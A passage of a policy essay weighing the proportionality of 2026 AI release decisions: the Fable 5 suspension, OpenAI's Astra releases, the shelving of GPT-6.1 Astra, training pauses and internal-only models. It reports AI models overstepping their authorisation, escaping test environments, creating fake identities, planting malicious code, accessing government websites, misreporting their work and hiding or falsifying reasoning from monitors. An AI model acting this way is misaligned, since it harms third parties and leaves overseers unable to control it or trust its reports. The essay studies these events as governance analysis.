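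Most of the method still has no agreed measurements. Nobody has established how much information a test must yield to be suitable, or when two tests are equally effective. In the meantime, the regulator has some room for judgment because EU courts are reluctant to redo complex technical assessments. A developer that wins a dispute over a test has shown only that the test was too burdensome, not that its release is justified.

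### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that was already in use. Because the state was restricting a company, the proportionality test applies in its original form, although American courts have not adopted all of it.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreign nationals in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic saw no way to comply except to disable both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls for such a purpose.

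Most of what is known about the reasons comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company wrote that the letter gave no specific details, and that officials had provided only spoken evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and none had found a method that worked universally. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and the government may have known more than it told the company.

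Preventing cyberattacks is a legitimate aim. Suitability is more doubtful, because a trick that works for foreigners also works for Americans and, if Anthropic is right about other models, attackers could use those instead. Still, the legal test requires only a slight contribution to the aim, and a government could argue that it was most worried about attackers abroad.

The order looks weakest on necessity. The government could have given Anthropic a few days to repair the safeguard, or had it switch off help with software flaws and leave the rest of the model running. It used a milder measure two weeks later, when it cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes how, in the same month, officials dealt with an OpenAI model before its launch.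 OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a few vetted partners first and released it widely in July, after further government tests. Nair (2026) links this to a new voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access up to 30 days before they release a model to trusted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he didn't want this kind of staged release to become the long-term arrangement, but it spared users from losing a model they had already built into their work.

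The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime. If those safeguards were enough, an order on 12 June to add them by a deadline might have been enough too. A defender of the order could reply that Anthropic worked so fast only because its models were offline, and that officials facing a possible attack shouldn't wait for proof.

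Access was easy to restore because the models ran on computers under Anthropic's control, but nobody could give back the 19 days. The people who lost access included defenders who had been using the models to find flaws, and thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #4* adds that the National Security Agency lost Mythos as well. Outsiders can't weigh these losses against the danger the government saw, because that danger is missing from the public record. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

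### The limited release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 without being ordered to, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its framework. By then it had other reasons for caution besides its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists similar escapes from test environments at Anthropic and Meta, and 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI had recorded in cyber tests of other models. Most of those actions involved Mythos 5, and they included attempts to create fake identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

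On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level and that it would soon release the model broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that only trusted testers would have access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities at first.

This does much better on necessity than an all-or-nothing choice. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet doesn't need a model that can break into a browser, so most users lose nothing when that ability is withheld. OpenAI can also widen or narrow access later, because it hosts the model. But it can't undo an attack by someone who gets past the safeguards, or an unauthorised action by the model itself, like those in AISI's simulations.

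Balance is harder to assess. The critical level describes what a model can do, not whether the benefits of a broad release are large enough. To check that, an outsider would need an estimate of what users gained over the previous model, the number of trusted testers and how OpenAI chose them, and the results that would have made OpenAI withdraw Astra. The evidence about the model's own tendencies was also thin, because Apollo Research's short tests were inconclusive. OpenAI judged all of this for itself while, as Axios notes, it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

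OpenAI's next release was more capable than its predecessor but less useful for permitted security work, because OpenAI withheld some of its abilities. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal test using recent flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore tightened the default limits, which it admits block some legitimate research. Attacks on fully protected targets still failed, and no model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

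### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Between those two releases, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as the *Wall Street Journal* had first reported. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the company held the model back because it didn't reliably stay within its scope and authorisation and didn't report well enough to users on what it had done.

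Jain also described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness", where laziness means a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The persistence that helps a model finish a difficult task can also lead it to break a restriction, so training against one fault may worsen the other.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that users give the model a million tasks a day. A cautious version finishes 80% of them and oversteps its authority in one task per 100,000. A persistent version finishes 90% and oversteps in one per 10,000. The persistent version completes 100,000 more tasks a day but takes 90 more unauthorised actions. If a tenth of those actions are irreversible, OpenAI would be accepting one irreversible action for about every 11,000 additional tasks completed.

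Whether that is worthwhile depends on the tasks and the actions. But an unfinished task is usually easy to repair, because the user can try again or do it herself, while the people harmed by an unauthorised action may not even be users. This favours the cautious version. In some work, though, stopping early is a serious fault, because it can also do lasting damage, as when a model stops halfway through restoring a hospital's records.

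The decision passes the necessity step easily. GPT-6 Astra was still available, so users lost only the improvement, and only for less than two months. OpenAI could also have released the model without the tools that let it overstep, or required a person to approve each risky action. Jain did not say in the statement whether the company considered these options, how often the model overstepped, or what rate would have been acceptable.

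Without that last figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the successor improves on the faults that led the company to shelve GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company used the time to establish stronger safeguards. But the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes, describes its alignment as mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra's, and finds it more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. A published threshold would have shown whether GPT-6.2 is still a clear improvement on that model or OpenAI changed its standard for release.

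### Pauses in training

A model can cause harm before its developer decides whether to release it, so developers have also paused training. OpenAI did so for its most capable systems in September, after disclosing that its models had accessed the websites of two US government agencies. Bloomberg reports that the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. If the danger is that a model in training reaches other people's computers, disconnecting it is milder than stopping training and probably about as effective, though it doesn't change the tendency that led the model to access those websites.

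The US government opposes a general pause. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that America can't pause because China won't, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This is the replacement argument applied to countries, and it has the same weakness, since China's leaders can use it too. It is also much weaker against a short pause to make a specific repair than against an open-ended pause.

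### Models that stay inside the company

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that by November many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models entirely.

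The sources are anonymous, and the report doesn't show how widespread the view is. But it fits what OpenAI has published about models that recognise tests and evade monitors. Both companies answered Mills. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security and might hold back again, even if that harmed its own interests.

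One proposal is to keep the strongest models for internal use, which exposes fewer people to them and keeps the release decision open. thezvi sees a danger in this, because the biggest risks may come from what companies do with their best models internally, and a government that blocks releases gives companies a reason to keep more of their work internal. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

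OpenAI has taken some precautions. GPT-6.2 Astra is its first public model to reach the "high" level for helping to improve AI systems. Infobae reports that before using the model more widely among its staff, OpenAI improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system, called Control Room, that can stop a model's tasks.

Anthropic already has a model of this kind. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company uses the unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. If Anthropic trains later models on that data, some of Model 2's traits could reach the public through them. The company should therefore assess Model 2 before training on the data, even though it has no plans to release the model.
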